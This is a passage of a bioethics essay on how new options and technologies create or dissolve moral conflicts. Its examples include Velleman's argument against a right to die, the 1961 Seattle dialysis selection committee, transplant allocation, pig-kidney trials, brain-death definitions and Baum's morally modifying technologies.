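Responsibility brings pressure to conform. In Dworkin's example, grandparents who want a boy can only hope for one until the parents are able to choose their child's sex, and then they can press the parents to choose a boy. Annegarn cites research on China that found about 103 to 107 boys are born for every 100 girls without intervention. The ratio is highest where families prefer sons, have few children and have easy access to sex-selection technology. This fits Dworkin's prediction, although we can't tell from the figures which parents gave in to pressure and which wanted a son themselves.

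New options can also change old ones. If a country starts to allow work on the Sabbath, people may still rest that day, but they can no longer be sure that everyone else will. John Rawls argued that nobody suffers from having a greater liberty, because nobody has to use it. Green (2012) explains in *Dworkin on choice* that Dworkin's answer is that everyone else gets the liberty too, so a person can reasonably object to it even if she never uses her own.

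Dworkin claims only that more choice is sometimes worse. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, points out that more choice can still be better for a society overall, and that where one option does harm, it makes more sense to regulate that option than to reduce choice in general. He also cites a review of 50 studies of "choice overload", which found an average effect of almost zero. Most of that research is about shopping, though, and a shopper overwhelmed by too many kinds of jeans has a different problem from the cashier, whose trouble comes from what other people do.

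### Staying alive by default

Velleman applies Dworkin's point to euthanasia. He assumes that patients never make mistakes, so only those who would benefit from dying ask to die. He argues that even then, a legal right to die would harm some patients.

His argument depends on the difference between having something by default and choosing it. Someone invited to dinner can still stay at home, but only by refusing, which may be awkward enough that she would rather go. She can consistently accept and wish that her host had never asked. Similarly, a patient who learns that she may choose euthanasia can go on living, but other people may now see her survival as her choice and expect her to justify it.

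That would matter less if she could ignore them. But Velleman thinks that for someone very ill, the company of other people may be most of what makes life worth living. Her relatives may be paying for her care and may be exhausted. They need not say anything, because she can guess what they might be thinking. If she cannot explain to their satisfaction why she wants to live, she may lose their respect, and with it her reason for living. Some made-up scores show how a patient who chooses perfectly can still lose:

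| | No offer | Declines the offer | Accepts the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient who enjoys her family's company | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Patient in pain that nobody can relieve | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The first patient accepts, because 4 is better than 2, but she ends up 6 worse off than if nobody had made the offer. Asking her beforehand whether she wants the option doesn't help, because the question puts her in much the same position as the offer.

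Velleman compares a right to die with a right to duel in a society obsessed with honour. Most duellists fight because refusing would disgrace them. If the law can prevent duels, a man can avoid fighting without refusing, so he keeps both his life and his reputation.

Some evidence suggests that people judge others more harshly when they think in terms of choice. In research co-authored by Nicole Stephens and reported by the Kellogg School of Management (2011), merely thinking about choices made people less empathetic. That makes Velleman's worry more plausible, but it doesn't show how families treat a dying relative.

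*Making Suicide an Option* (2009), a blog post about Velleman's paper, observes that the harm depends on other people's attitudes. If everyone thought a life of dependence was worth living, no patient would need to defend living one. The post also doubts that a change in the law would make people see ordinary survival as a choice. Both points are reasonable, but the first is little comfort to a patient whose family is impatient, because she can't change what they think.

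### The patients who need the option

The second patient in the table is a serious problem for anyone who wants to withhold the offer, because she gains 10 if she can choose to die and stays in pain if she can't. A ban on euthanasia may leave her in agony to spare someone else an awkward decision, whereas a ban on duels rarely takes away something a person badly needs.

Velleman believes that some patients are morally entitled to help in dying, and he says he has not weighed his argument against every opposing consideration. In a later version of *Against the Right to Die*, he adds that if many patients were both competent and entitled to choose euthanasia, society might have to offer it even though the offer would harm others. He already accepts this tradeoff for refusing treatment. Patients have a right not to be drugged or cut open against their will, even though it gives some of them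 a way to end their lives that they may wish they didn't have.

Much depends on whether competent patients are entitled to choose death. Brock (1992) argues in *Voluntary Active Euthanasia* that they have a strong case. People let patients refuse life-saving treatment because they value self-determination and well-being, and euthanasia can serve both. Velleman replies that the right to refuse treatment is a right against assault, which does not extend to a right to die. He also thinks that most competent patients would be wrong to choose death, because their dignity as persons is intact. A reader who rejects that view has much less reason to accept his conclusion.

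Velleman himself proposes permitting doctors to help patients die but never requiring it, because he doubts that any general rule could separate the two patients in the table. A doctor who knew both could raise the subject with the second and say nothing to the first. But Velleman admits that some patients who need help would not get it, so the second patient's serious claim might still go unmet. The proposal also spares the first patient a burden by placing a heavy one on the doctor, who would have to judge whose life is still worth living. A patient who disagreed would have no right to overrule the doctor.

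### A weapon that leaves both sides worse off

Harm of this kind can also run in both directions, when two agents each have to worry about what the other could do. Suppose two governments share a border, and a score measures how secure each keeps its own citizens. At first neither is able to attack, so both restrain themselves and each gets 3. Then both develop a weapon that lets them strike. The table gives A's score first:

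| | B restrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A strikes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by striking and 3 by restraining. If B strikes, A gets 1 by striking and 0 by restraining. Whatever B does, A does better by striking, and the same is true of B. So both strike and each gets 1, although each can still do everything it could do before. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

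The governments could also reach this result one step at a time. If only A has the weapon, A gets 4 and B gets 0. B then has a good reason to build its own, which raises its score from 0 to 1 and cuts A's from 4 to 1. Each government improves its own score when it acquires the weapon, but their combined score falls from 6 to 4 and then to 2.

Most people think that a government has a duty not to attack innocent people across the border, as well as a duty to protect its own citizens. If so, each government must now either attack those people or leave its own citizens exposed. If it owed nothing to foreigners, the decision would be easy, even if the result was bad. Neither government had to make this choice when attacking was impossible, so if the losses are grave, the weapon has created a tragic tradeoff for both.

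Making both governments more capable in every way would not change their decisions. If every score in the table were ten times higher, both would still strike, and each would get 10. That is better than the original 3, so their new powers would have left them better off overall. But each would get 20 less than if both had held back, and they would still be attacking each other's citizens.

### When it helps to be unable to act

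The economist Thomas Schelling showed that a negotiator can gain from having fewer options. In one of his examples, which Velleman describes, a union leader's members will not approve a pay cut. Suppose the union values keeping its current pay at 3, taking a cut at 2 and a walkout at 1. Management wants a cut but prefers current pay to a walkout. If the leader can't agree to a cut, management offers current pay and the union gets 3. If he can, management may hold out for one, and he has to choose between a cut and a walkout, worth 2 and 1. An ambassador who can't reach his head of state for new instructions has the same advantage.

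This works only if the other side knows about the inability and responds to it. It can also backfire. If management's board has forbidden any contract without a cut, neither negotiator can give way, and the walkout happens even though both sides wanted to avoid it.

Disarming alone would be disastrous for either government on the border. If A destroys its weapon, B still does better by striking, so A's score falls from 1 to 0. The two governments need a way to disarm together. If A could bind itself to disarm if and only if B did, B would score 3 by accepting and 1 by refusing, so it would do better to accept.

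A treaty that penalizes striking would also work. Suppose a government that strikes loses an amount *f*. If the other side restrains, striking then yields 4 − *f*, compared with 3 for restraint. If the other side strikes, striking yields 1 − *f*, compared with 0 for restraint. Restraint is therefore the better choice in both cases if *f* is above 1.

Each government needs to be able to show the other what it has given up, and to make a promise it can't later break. These are capabilities too, but they differ from the ability to strike harder. Disarmament is only as reliable as the inspections, because a government that secretly kept its weapon could get 4. A government that destroys its weapon also still knows how to build another.

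If both governments can meet all their serious duties at 3, a reliable treaty dissolves the conflict. Neither has to attack anyone or leave its own people exposed, and neither was entitled to the 4 it could have won by striking alone. But if the weapon was also the only way to stop a massacre in a third country, disarming would abandon the victims, who, like the patient in pain, need the option that endangers others.

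### When two people cannot both do their duty

Both governments would be better off if they could trust each other, but some conflicts between people remain even with trust. In *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, McConnell (1988) describes cases in which one person ought to do A and another ought to do B. Each can do their own act, but they can't both succeed. He calls this a genuine interpersonal moral conflict only if both duties come from the same moral system. Two enemy soldiers who each feel obliged to kill the other don't qualify if they follow different moralities.

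McConnell's main example is Antigone and Creon. Her duty to bury her brother conflicts with Creon's duties to keep his word and preserve the peace, which require him to stop her. (In a note, McConnell calls this too simple, citing Nussbaum's view that both characters distort their society's morality by attending to only part of it.) Antigone's conflict with Creon is separate from any dilemma of her own. Even if both are sure what they ought to do, one of them will fail to do it.

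A conflict between two people's duties is less of a problem for logic than a single person's dilemma. "Ought" implies "can" still holds, since each person can do what they ought to do. Agglomeration doesn't cause a contradiction either, because it combines the duties of one person, and no single person could choose both Antigone's act and Creon's. McConnell concludes that conflicts between people are easier to accept than dilemmas within one person. He doubts that any plausible moral theory could completely rule out conflicts between people, though some theories produce far fewer than others.

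Making Antigone and Creon more capable would not resolve their conflict. If she learned to dig faster and he hired more guards, she would still want to bury her brother and he would still want to stop her. Better laws might end the conflict, as Hegel hoped, but not if Creon had sworn to the city that he would stop the burial, because no power could then let him keep his word and let her do her duty.

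McConnell also gives a lighter example. Sally and Frank have each promised a daughter a Cabbage Patch doll for her birthday tomorrow, and the only shop in town that sells them has one left. Neither knows about the other. Faster cars for both parents would affect only who reached the shop first, whereas a second doll would let both keep their promises. The conflict is contingent, but it depends on the supply of dolls, which neither parent can increase simply by becoming better at shopping.

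### Who decides?

Suppose Sally and Frank meet at the shop. McConnell thinks knowing about the conflict would not help them, because neither could agree to give up their integrity so the other could keep a promise. That seems too pessimistic when only a doll is at stake. They could toss a coin, and the loser could ask his or her daughter to wait a week. But the coin toss only settles which promise to keep, and the other daughter still has no doll on her birthday.

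The governments face a similar question when they write their treaty. Suppose one version gives A 4 and B 2, and another gives A 2 and B 4. Both versions are better for both sides than fighting, but each government prefers a different one. The tactic in Schelling's union leader example then becomes dangerous. If each parliament forbids its negotiators to accept less than 4, there will be no treaty and each side will get 1. Whether the dispute over terms is tragic depends on what a score of 2 means. If everyone at that level is safe, the governments are just haggling, but if people at that level will die for lack of protection, the treaty has moved the tragic conflict from the war to the negotiations.

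A treaty with a penalty also needs someone who can impose the penalty. An enforcer strong enough to punish both governments is also strong enough to threaten them, so the governments have to trust it or find a way to restrain it. The arrangement may still be a large improvement, since a court with limited powers is much less dangerous than two armies. But the people on both sides of the border now depend on whoever controls the court.

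The enforcer may also have to choose between serious claims. McConnell argues that if a third party had the power to decide which parent could keep a promise, that decision would be a moral one. Suppose the doll were instead the last dose of a drug that each daughter needs to survive, and a pharmacist had to decide who gets it. She could prevent a fight between the parents, but she would face the same choice as the lifeguard with two swimmers. She could draw lots to give each girl an equal chance, but she would need a second dose to save them both.

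## Life-saving machines and the choices they created

In the summer of 1961, seven people in Seattle faced a choice much like that of the pharmacist with one dose and two sick girls. They had to decide which patients with kidney failure would get a machine that could keep them alive, knowing the others would die. A few years earlier, nobody could have faced that decision, because such patients always died.

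### From certain death to a shortage of machines

Kidneys filter waste out of the blood. When they fail permanently, the waste poisons the patient, who usually dies within weeks or months. Alexander (1962), who covered the Seattle programme for *Life* magazine, wrote that about 100,000 Americans died this way each year.

According to Blagg's *The History of Home Hemodialysis* (1997), Willem Kolff developed the first useful artificial kidney in the Netherlands in 1942, for patients whose own kidneys might recover. Patients with permanent kidney failure needed the treatment, called dialysis, every few days for life, and doctors soon ran out of blood vessels to connect the machine to. In 1960 Belding Scribner and colleagues at the University of Washington solved this problem with a U-shaped Teflon tube that stayed in the patient's arm, so staff could connect the machine repeatedly.

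Their first patient, a machinist named Clyde Shields, was still alive when Alexander's article appeared. But after four patients, Scribner's team accepted nobody new for 13 months. The equipment needed work, and the research money would not last. Blagg notes that the hospital could not have stopped treating the first four without bad publicity. Meanwhile, doctors who had heard about the treatment pleaded for places for their patients, and the team tried hard to keep the story out of the newspapers.

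Alexander reports that about one in 50 of the dying patients was medically suited to the treatment, which would be 2,000 people a year nationwide. The tube had saved four people, so all the others now had a reason to ask for help.

### How the Seattle committee chose

The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962 with a $250,000 grant from a private foundation and some other funds. Treatment cost $15,000 per patient per year, so the grant alone could have kept only about eight people alive for two years, even if the centre had spent nothing on beds or equipment. By November it had five patients and planned to add five more by the end of the year.

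The local medical society had appointed a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a union leader and a surgeon to choose them. The members were unpaid and their names were secret. In the Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death*, John Darrah, a pastor who served on the committee, recalls that his first reaction to the invitation was "No, thank you!"

Doctors first screened out anyone who was medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. On their advice, the committee also turned away people over 45 and children. People over 45 were more likely to develop other illnesses. The doctors feared that the treatment would terrify a child, and they did not want to reject parents to make room for children. The committee itself decided to consider only residents of Washington State, because their taxes had paid for much of the research.

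Alexander says these rules improved a candidate's odds from one in 50 to about one in four. The odds improved because the committee excluded some people from consideration, not because it had more machines, and the people it excluded still died. The residence rule eliminated the first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state.

To choose among the rest, members considered age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, and past and future performance at work. Blagg (1985), in *Chronic renal failure*, lists "social worth" among the grounds for selection. From the members' memories, Alexander reconstructed a meeting at which they had two places and five candidates:

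- A housewife from Walla Walla, with two children, would have had to move to Seattle, and her husband could not afford it.
- A chemist and an accountant had the best educations.
- A small businessman had three children, and his doctor had mentioned that he was active in his church.
- An aircraft worker had six children but was already too ill to work.

The union leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than one with six. After an hour and a half, the committee chose the aircraft worker and the businessman, John Myers. Alexander remarked that a future candidate should father many children, throw away all his money and fall ill when few other men were dying of the same disease.

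Several members were uneasy. The surgeon said he felt deep regret whenever he heard that someone they had passed over had died, and wondered whether they had chosen the wrong man. But he also slept better after a committee case than after deciding one of his own. The committee relocated part of the conflict from doctors to volunteers, and keeping the candidates anonymous made the choice easier to bear, but neither helped the three people who were not chosen.

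The lawyer pointed out that the rejected patients would have died with or without a committee, which is a fair defence against the charge of killing them. But each of them could have lived if the members had voted differently, and that had never been true of a patient with kidney failure before 1960.

Imagining that dialysis had never been invented helps to separate the conflicts the machine created from those it only made visible. Without dialysis, nobody would have had to choose between the chemist and the aircraft worker, so the machine created that conflict. But patients with money and connections would still have had better medical care than patients without them. The committee's habit of valuing some lives above others was also much older than the machine, and writing the criteria down made that habit easier to see and criticize.

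### Two decisions and a cycle of methods

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt describe how societies handle such shortages. They separate the decision about how much of a life-saving good to provide from the decision about who gets it. In Seattle, donors and foundations made the first decision when they gave the centre its budget, and the committee made the second. The first attracts less attention because it doesn't identify particular people. Yet the committee had to turn people away only because the budget was too small, and the banker told Alexander that the committee could take care of everyone if Congress provided the money.

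How much a society can change the first decision depends on why the good is scarce. Mehlman (1985), in *Rationing Expensive Lifesaving Medical Treatments*, distinguishes several reasons. Penicillin was scarce during the Second World War because nobody knew how to synthesise it. The army often gave it first to soldiers with venereal disease because they could return to battle sooner than the wounded. New treatments may be scarce because doctors are still testing them, and others because nobody will pay for them. Dialysis in 1962 was scarce for both these reasons. Alexander reports that many doctors wanted to wait for the results from Seattle before opening more centres, even if funds were unlimited.

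For the second decision, a society can use a market, an accountable public body, a lottery or custom. According to a contemporary review in Kirkus Reviews (1978), *Tragic Choices* finds each of these untenable by itself and concludes that societies usually move in cycles. They adopt a method, come to see which of their values it violates, and reform it, until the reform is challenged in the same way.

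Dialysis shows why these tradeoffs keep moving. If a hospital sells places to the highest bidder, poor patients die. A committee can take need into account, but it has to rank people's lives. A lottery treats everyone equally, but it may give the last place to someone who will die of another disease within a month while a parent of six goes without. The members of Seattle's committee discussed drawing straws at their first meeting, and the surgeon nearly voted for it. Some cities copied the committee, while doctors elsewhere thought a physician should decide or patients should be treated in the order they arrived.

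The Kirkus reviewer complains that the book never asks whether a society should refuse some inventions because they create scarcity, a question the social critic Ivan Illich had raised. Refusing dialysis would have spared the committee its work and treated all the candidates alike, but John Myers would have died and the other four would have gained nothing from his death. It is therefore a poor way to avoid a tragic choice.

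The reviewer also reports the book's general view that the better a society becomes at producing new goods, the more scarcity it is likely to face. Dialysis in the 1960s supports this view, but events in the United States over the next ten years are harder to reconcile with it.

### What public money ended

One of the people the committee turned down was a 15-year-old girl whose father was a friend of the engineer Albert Babb. Babb and Scribner were already building a machine to supply several hospital beds. In response to her rejection, they made a smaller version for a single patient, and in 1964 the girl began treating herself at home with her mother's help. The smaller machine became the model for later dialysis machines around the world. This illustrates van den Hoven and colleagues' idea that an unmet obligation can prompt an invention.

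Home treatment was cheaper because it needed no staff. In the late 1960s, when the Seattle centre was short of money, it decided to treat all new patients at home and pressed its 47 existing outpatients to switch. Of these, 44 completed the training. Blagg calls the measure "draconian" but says it let the centre treat as many people as its funds allowed, and that the patients did extremely well. Patients lost the choice of where to be treated, which is far less serious than losing the treatment.

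By 1971 private insurance and state funds could pay for every patient doctors referred to the centre, and the committee disbanded. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, to almost all Americans with kidney failure. About 11,000 people were on dialysis when coverage began in July 1973. The programme had 70,000 patients by 1983. The American Kidney Fund's *Kidney failure* (2026) reports that 557,869 Americans are now on dialysis.

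The law dissolved the Seattle committee's conflict for these patients by changing the first decision. Once the government paid for everyone, no one had to make the second decision, about who could have dialysis.

The cost rose much faster than expected. By the mid-1980s the programme cost over $2 billion a year, although Medicare was paying slightly less per session in 1984 than in 1973. Blagg attributes the growth to the rising number of patients. In 2024, traditional Medicare and its patients spent $7.6 billion on outpatient dialysis alone, according to *Outpatient dialysis services* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments.

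Many of the new patients were people the old committees would have rejected. Between 1977 and 1993 the median age of new patients rose from 54 to 60, and the share whose kidneys had failed because of diabetes rose from 7.7 to 35.2 percent. Black Americans were 12.5 percent of the population in 1993 but 29.1 percent of new patients. Kidney disease became more common over these years, but part of the growth in patient numbers came from needs that had always existed. As with the boats that brought more swimmers within reach, the number of people with a claim to treatment grew along with the means to treat them, though here the supply largely kept up.

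Whether the cost relocated the tragedy depends on what else Congress would have done with the money. Blagg suggests that the cost may have made Congress slower to consider health insurance for everyone. If so, some people with other diseases may have died for lack of care that a wider programme would have paid for. That is plausible but hard to establish, because Congress might have spent the money on something else. Patients also competed for public money before dialysis. The Seattle banker asked where the government would stop if it paid for kidney patients, since blind people, deaf people and alcoholics needed help too. Paying for dialysis made their unmet needs more visible by showing that Congress could cover one disease completely.

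In countries with less money, committees still decide who gets dialysis. *Disparities in dialysis allocation* describes one at Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town, a city of 3.7 million people, which had about 150 dialysis places between 2008 and 2012. *End-stage kidney disease and rationing of kidney replacement therapy* describes another in South Africa's Free State province, where 11 of the 17 dialysis centres are private and serve people with insurance, so some patients get dialysis through insurance and others through the committee. The doctors know how to save these patients, as doctors in Seattle do, so better machines would help mainly by being cheaper.

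### When to stop

Alexander had asked in 1962 what would happen if a patient on the machine had a stroke or got cancer. While places were scarce, taking him off would have saved someone else, so his doctors would have had a reason to give up on him unrelated to his own good. Public funding removed that pressure but left the question of whether he was better off continuing.

The *Harveian Oration 2025*, a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, describes patients who realise that dialysis is only prolonging a miserable end to their lives. When the patient, family and doctors agree to stop dialysis, the staff treat the symptoms and the patient dies within a week or so. The speaker considers this ethical and objects to calling it assisted dying.

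Dialysis created the decision about whether to stop treatment, since before 1960 patients with kidney failure simply died of it. But people who face this decision have usually gained years of life first, and a patient who is ready to die may give up very little by stopping. The choice is closer to tragic when a patient is torn between ending her own suffering and staying alive for a child. A treatment that left her feeling well might help her, but more dialysis places cannot.

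### Who gets a transplant

A transplanted kidney usually gives a patient a longer and freer life than dialysis. Surgeons in Boston performed the first successful transplant from a living donor in 1954, between identical twins, and drugs later allowed people to receive kidneys from strangers. Many patients whom dialysis keeps alive therefore have a claim to a transplant, but there are not enough kidneys for all of them.

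The American Kidney Fund counts 97,059 people on the US waiting list and 28,378 kidney transplants in 2025. UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026), from the nonprofit that has long helped run the transplant network, gives a lower transplant figure of 27,573, which is 102 fewer than in 2024. Even at the higher rate, clearing the list would take more than three years if nobody joined it.

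Dialysis has made this queue much longer, because most of the people in it would be dead without the treatment. The queue is therefore not a sign of failure.

The American rules for deciding who gets a kidney have changed repeatedly, much as Calabresi and Bobbitt would predict. The current rules give weight to how long a patient has waited, how well the organ matches and, for the kidneys likely to last longest, how long the patient is likely to live. Children, whom the Seattle committee excluded, now have some priority.

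A formula for estimating kidney function included an adjustment for race that made Black patients appear healthier than they were, so many began to accumulate waiting time too late. From January 2023 the transplant network required hospitals to correct these patients' waiting times. The *OPTN/SRTR 2023 Annual Data Report* (2025) shows that Black adults had the largest increase in transplants from deceased donors that year. The correction was fair, but it added no kidneys, so other people had to wait longer. The same report found that 11.4 percent of candidates had waited five years or more.

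Another dispute is over kidneys that go to someone further down the waiting list. A kidney deteriorates within hours, and offering it to each patient in order can take so long that it goes to waste. Skipping ahead may save the organ, but it passes over people who have waited for years. SRTR, the national transplant registry, describes the practice as a growing concern.

Public money cannot end this shortage as easily as it ended the dialysis shortage, because the supply depends on people giving up their organs. Mehlman suggests that even this scarcity may be partly economic, since large payments might persuade more people to donate. But most sellers in a kidney market would probably be poor. Living donors also face a choice that did not exist before 1954. A healthy woman whose brother has kidney failure can now save him from dialysis at some risk to herself, and if she declines, she may have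 to explain why.

### Pig kidneys

If surgeons could use animal kidneys, they would not need more human donors. The company eGenesis breeds pigs with edited genes so that the human immune system is less likely to attack their organs. Between March 2024 and September 2026, five patients received kidneys from these pigs under rules that let very ill people try unapproved treatments.

The first patient died after 52 days, of heart problems unrelated to the transplant. Mass General Brigham's *How a pig-kidney xenotransplant served as a successful bridge to human transplant* describes a more successful case. Tim Andrews, then 66, received a pig kidney in January 2025 and lived without dialysis for 271 days. His doctors reduced the drugs that suppressed his immune system because of an infection, and the kidney later failed. He received a human kidney in January 2026. Another of the five has since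 set a record by passing nine months with a working pig kidney.

Larger trials are under way. United Therapeutics began the first, EXPAND, with an operation at NYU Langone Health in New York. A second United Therapeutics trial, *Study to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy of the GGTA1 KO Thymokidney*, is recruiting 50 people. It accepts patients who are not eligible for a human kidney and some who are unlikely to live long enough to get one. eGenesis expects to start a trial of 33 patients in early 2027.

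The pig kidney kept Andrews off dialysis for nine months, but he still needed a human kidney, and that kidney could not go to someone else on the waiting list. If pig kidneys only sustain people until a human organ is available, more candidates will stay alive and the list may get longer. Pig kidneys would dissolve the conflict over human kidneys only if they lasted long enough to replace them.

The trials have also created a conflict between a patient's freedom and other people's safety. A pig kidney might pass on an infection that could spread to the patient's family and then to the public, so researchers want to monitor recipients for many years, possibly for life. But research participants have the right to withdraw at any time. The Hastings Center (2025), a bioethics institute, reports that researchers disagree about whether recipients should have to agree in advance to lifelong monitoring.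 Some call such an agreement a "Ulysses contract", after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not go to the Sirens.

The Hastings Center's *Ethical Considerations for First-In-Human Pig Kidney Xenotransplant Clinical Trials* recommends letting patients withdraw and relying on ordinary public health measures if they later show symptoms. It also opposes compulsory monitoring of partners and relatives, who never enrolled. This resolves the conflict between individual freedom and public safety in favour of the individual, and leaves the public with some risk. The conflict would end if breeders could guarantee infection-free pigs. Andrews's doctors found no sign that he had caught an infection from the pig, but results from a few patients can't show that the risk is negligible.

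Choosing participants for clinical trials raises some of the Seattle committee's problems in a new form. Mehlman observes that when a treatment is experimental, the question is often who should bear the risk. The usual answer is the sickest patients, because they have least to lose. *Xenotransplantation clinical trials and equitable patient selection* disputes this, arguing that the balance of risk and benefit may be worse for very ill people, that restricting trials to them conflicts with fair selection, and that it may compromise their consent, since a person who expects to die soon may agree to almost anything.

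The pigs are the other new parties. Anyone who thinks animals have serious moral claims will count their deaths among the harms. People already kill vastly more pigs for food, and saving a life is a much better reason to kill one, but the pig may still have a claim that goes unmet.

### The ventilator and the meaning of death

Polio can paralyse the muscles people use to breathe. During an epidemic in Copenhagen in 1952, 27 of the first 31 patients who needed help breathing died. The anaesthetist Bjørn Ibsen then put a tube into a girl's windpipe and squeezed air into her lungs from a rubber bag. Some 1,500 students took turns squeezing bags for other patients, and the death rate fell by more than half. Mechanical ventilators soon did this work, and hospitals began to build intensive care units around them.

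Many patients needed a ventilator only until they recovered. Others had brain injuries so severe that they would never wake or breathe on their own again, but their hearts kept beating while the machine ran. Switching it off might seem like killing them, but leaving it on could take up a bed that would save someone else. In 1957 a group of anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII about this problem. He answered that doctors had no duty to use extraordinary means to prolong life, and that it was up to doctors to determine when a patient had died.

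In August 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School published "A Definition of Irreversible Coma". It proposed treating patients as dead if they did not respond to anything, could not move or breathe unaided and had no reflexes. Doctors would repeat the tests after at least 24 hours and could confirm the result by recording the brain's electrical activity. The committee said a new definition was needed because these patients burdened their families, hospitals and others who needed the beds, and because the old definition could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplant. Christiaan Barnard had performed the first human heart transplant eight months earlier.

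Danaher and Sætra use this history to illustrate how a new option can change moral beliefs. Ventilators could preserve organs that surgeons would previously have lost, which raised the question of whether to keep a body on a ventilator for that purpose. Most ethicists eventually agreed that this was permissible, preferably with the person's prior consent. Many transplant patients are alive because of that agreement. It also affected kidney research, because before trying pig kidneys in living patients, surgeons tested them in the bodies of people whom doctors had declared brain dead.

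But the definition changed no patient's condition. It ended a conflict between the donor's claim not to be killed and the recipient's need for an organ by classifying the donor as already dead. If the donor was dead, the apparent conflict rested on a mistake about who was alive. If not, the committee lowered a moral threshold and left the donor's claim unmet. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected that nobody knows exactly where the line between life and death lies. He accepted turning off the ventilator, but not keeping it running so that doctors could take organs.

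Some families don't accept the definition either. In 2013 doctors in California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, brain dead after surgery. Her family believed she was alive and moved her to New Jersey, where the law makes an exception for religious objections. Her heart kept beating for more than four years.

This disagreement reflects an uncertainty that was already in the idea of death, and the ventilator exposed it by separating events that had always happened together. Without the machine, a person whose brain stopped working also stopped breathing, and her heart stopped within minutes, so nobody needed to say which of these events was her death. The practical conflict was new, because in 1950 no surgeon could have taken a beating heart from a warm body.

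The definition also did not affect most decisions about life support, because many patients who will never recover are not brain dead. Karen Ann Quinlan fell into a coma in 1975, at age 21, and in 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed her father to have her ventilator removed. She kept breathing on her own and lived until 1985. Courts and hospitals came to accept that patients, or relatives on their behalf, may refuse such treatment. That usually settles who decides, though the relatives may still find the decision terrible.

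### Restarting the blood

When doctors withdraw a ventilator from someone who is not brain dead, that person can still become an organ donor. The medical team waits for the heart to stop, typically waits about five more minutes, and then declares death. Surgeons then have to work fast because organs soon deteriorate without blood.

This kind of donation depends heavily on trust that doctors will not give up on a patient for the sake of her organs. HealthDay's *Mistrust fuels drop in deceased organ donations, kidney transplants* (2026) reports that donations from deceased people in the United States fell in 2025 for the first time in more than a decade. An analysis linked the fall to rare but widely publicised reports of staff preparing patients who still showed signs of life for organ removal. Kidney transplants fell by less than half a percent, a small effect that may have had other causes.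 But if people refuse to donate because they fear for their safety, fewer patients waiting for kidneys will receive them.

In a newer technique called normothermic regional perfusion, surgeons wait until the donor has been declared dead, block the arteries that lead to the brain, and use a pump to restore the flow of warm blood to the organs. This keeps the organs in better condition, so more of them are fit to transplant. If surgeons restore circulation in the chest, the donor's heart may start beating again inside the body.

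American states generally define death as the irreversible loss of either circulation or all brain function. Critics argue that circulation can't have stopped irreversibly if surgeons restart it a few minutes later, and the American College of Physicians called for a pause in 2021. Supporters reply that the loss was permanent in the relevant sense, because the patient or her family had refused resuscitation and her circulation would never have returned on its own. They argue that the pump supports the organs without reviving the patient.

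Blocking the arteries to the brain is the hardest part to defend. If the donor is dead, it only ensures that no blood reaches her brain by accident. If she is not yet dead, the surgeons are making sure that she dies. The person who needs her liver has a serious claim to help, but that claim would not entitle him to have surgeons make sure she dies.

Surgeons may be able to avoid this part of the conflict. Some keep donated hearts and livers alive in machines outside the body, and in 2025 a team at Vanderbilt University reported transplanting hearts after flushing them with a cold preserving solution, without restarting them in the donor. If these methods work as well as restoring circulation in the donor and hospitals can afford them, surgeons will not need to block the arteries to the donor's brain, but they will still have to be right that a person whose heart stopped five minutes ago is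 dead.

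## Inventions meant to sidestep a moral dispute

A surgeon who keeps a donated heart alive in a machine never has to restart it inside the donor. People who disagree about whether restarting it would be wrong can all accept her method without changing their minds. The bioethicist Matthew Baum thinks engineers should look for such methods on purpose. Baum (2014), in *Technological Solutions to Moral Problems*, calls them "morally modifying technologies" and describes them as follows:

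- They neither settle the moral disagreement nor take a side in it.
- They make the disagreement matter less in practice.
- They often work no better than the technology they replace, and may work worse, so without their moral advantage they might seem redundant.

Van den Hoven and colleagues' argument for innovation is mainly about an agent who accepts several obligations and cannot meet them all, whereas Baum writes about people who disagree about what the obligations are. If two groups have no useful option that both find acceptable, at least one of them has to give way. A morally modifying technology adds an option that both find acceptable.

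One of Baum's examples is a machine that collects the blood a patient is losing and returns it to her body. With it, doctors could save a bleeding child whose parents' religion forbids transfusions, without anyone having to decide whether the parents may refuse one. But the machine can only return blood the child already had. A child with a disease that stops her from making enough blood still needs a donor, so the dispute is as urgent as before.

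Baum also describes a ventilator with a timer that has to be reset at regular intervals. Some people believe doctors may decline to start a treatment but may not stop one. With the timer, doctors can let treatment end by not resetting the ventilator. This helps only if the objection is to switching the machine off. Someone who objects because the patient will die has no reason to prefer the timer, since the patient dies either way.

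### The limits Baum concedes

In *Limits of Technological Solutions to Moral Problems*, Baum responded to a reader's worries about his proposal by discussing when it would be a bad idea. The most obvious danger is that scientists will abandon something valuable for an inferior substitute. His example is a "lung on a chip", a device Harvard researchers were developing that contains living human lung cells. If it predicts the effects of new drugs as well as animal experiments do, nobody loses anything by switching. But funders who don't understand its limits might assume it can replace animals in all lung research.

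Society may also have to pay for both the original technology and its substitute. Baum thinks the substitute can be worth the expense, because a moral dispute does harm of its own and more people may use a treatment that nobody objects to.

His last worry is that funding a substitute whenever some group dislikes a line of research could amount to censorship. Baum replies that science should not have unlimited freedom, and mentions the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The study is a good reason for limits, but almost everyone now condemns it, so the example is less helpful when people still disagree about whether the research wrongs anyone, which is when a sidestep is needed.

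### Stem cells without embryos

Baum's main example concerns stem cells. About five or six days after fertilisation, a human embryo contains cells that can become any tissue in the body. Researchers can grow these embryonic stem cells indefinitely and hope to use them to repair damaged organs, but extracting the cells normally destroys the embryo. Some people regard that as killing a human being, while others think it would be wrong to abandon patients for the sake of a cluster of cells.

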